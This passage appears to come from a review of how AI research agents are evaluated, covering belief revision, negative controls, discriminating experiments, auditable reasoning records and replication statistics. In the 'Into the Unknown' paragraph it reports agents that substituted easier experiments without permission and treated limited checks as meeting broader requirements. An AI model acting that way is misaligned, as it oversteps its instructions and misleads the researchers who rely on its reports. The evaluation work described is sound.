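The comparison favours the humans, because many of the questions came from their own findings and the agents had only four hours for each problem. Experts who reviewed some of the work found both good and bad experimental decisions. Agents sometimes rejected a mechanism that the evidence contradicted. Claude Fable 5.1, however, recognised a possible numerical error in a fusion simulation but didn't run the test that could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

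Older models often failed to revise their beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records and changed a belief after a contrary result in 26%. A language model labelled the records, so these figures depend on its judgement and on how fully the agents wrote down their reasoning.

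### Which checks work

A successful intervention supports an explanation more strongly when rival explanations predict a different result. In 39 of Gogleva and colleagues' simulated networks, several faults fitted the first observations, but experiments could identify the true one. In 24 of these, a single experiment could rule out every alternative. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent that commits to the predictions of several hypotheses, then chooses the intervention on which they differ most. In Gogleva and colleagues' tests, supplying such predictions typically raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. However, the predictions came from the simulator, and a real laboratory would have to derive them from uncertain models.

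Negative controls, in which nothing relevant changes, can reveal errors in the evaluation. A reviewer of Gogleva and colleagues' paper noticed that an intervention that did nothing could score two thirds, because the scoring program gave credit for traits that were already healthy. After the correction, doing nothing still scored 15%, since random noise could push borderline traits into the healthy range. Zhang and Li's negative control shuffled the cells and genes without changing the evidence. The agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when they repeated the task unchanged, so the shuffling had no effect.

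Agents also gave far fewer unsupported answers after the evidence had been removed when Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", and they were just as accurate on the original data. The option did not help when the evidence pointed to another answer. Language models that judged the agents' work initially tended to prefer runs that ignored reversed evidence, because they were comparing answers with the original answer key. Once they were instructed to grade the use of evidence, they usually preferred the runs that followed it.

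Stating assumptions and reporting diagnostics can help people decide which estimates to trust. Chou and colleagues applied their review step to 231 simulated datasets, and the 39 estimates it rejected had larger errors than the rest. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) makes agents record their hypotheses, tests and degrees of belief. Without this protocol, the agent did not explicitly update its beliefs. The record makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but a belief that survives may be correct or may not have been tested severely.

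An agent's own checks are less dependable. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that agents working on open research problems treated limited checks as evidence that they had met broader requirements. They also replaced required experiments with fewer or easier ones without permission. All their submissions were incomplete or fell short of the scientists' standard, even though the agents could retry up to five times.

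Repeating an evaluation shows how much its results vary. In three runs on the same ACED systems, GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 43%, 22% and 31% of them. But agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right. Zhang and Li's agents gave consistent answers, many of which did not depend on the data.

None of these evaluations measured how often a new laboratory experiment catches an AI system's false causal claims, but the statistical case for replication is strong. Suppose agents propose 1,000 causes, of which 100 are real, and test each with an experiment that detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. The tests would report 80 real effects and 45 false ones. Repeating the experiment independently for these 125 would leave 64 real effects and about 2 false ones. Replication doesn't correct an error if it repeats the original flaw. Reanalysing the workers' earnings with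 the same faulty records, for example, would give the wrong sign every time.
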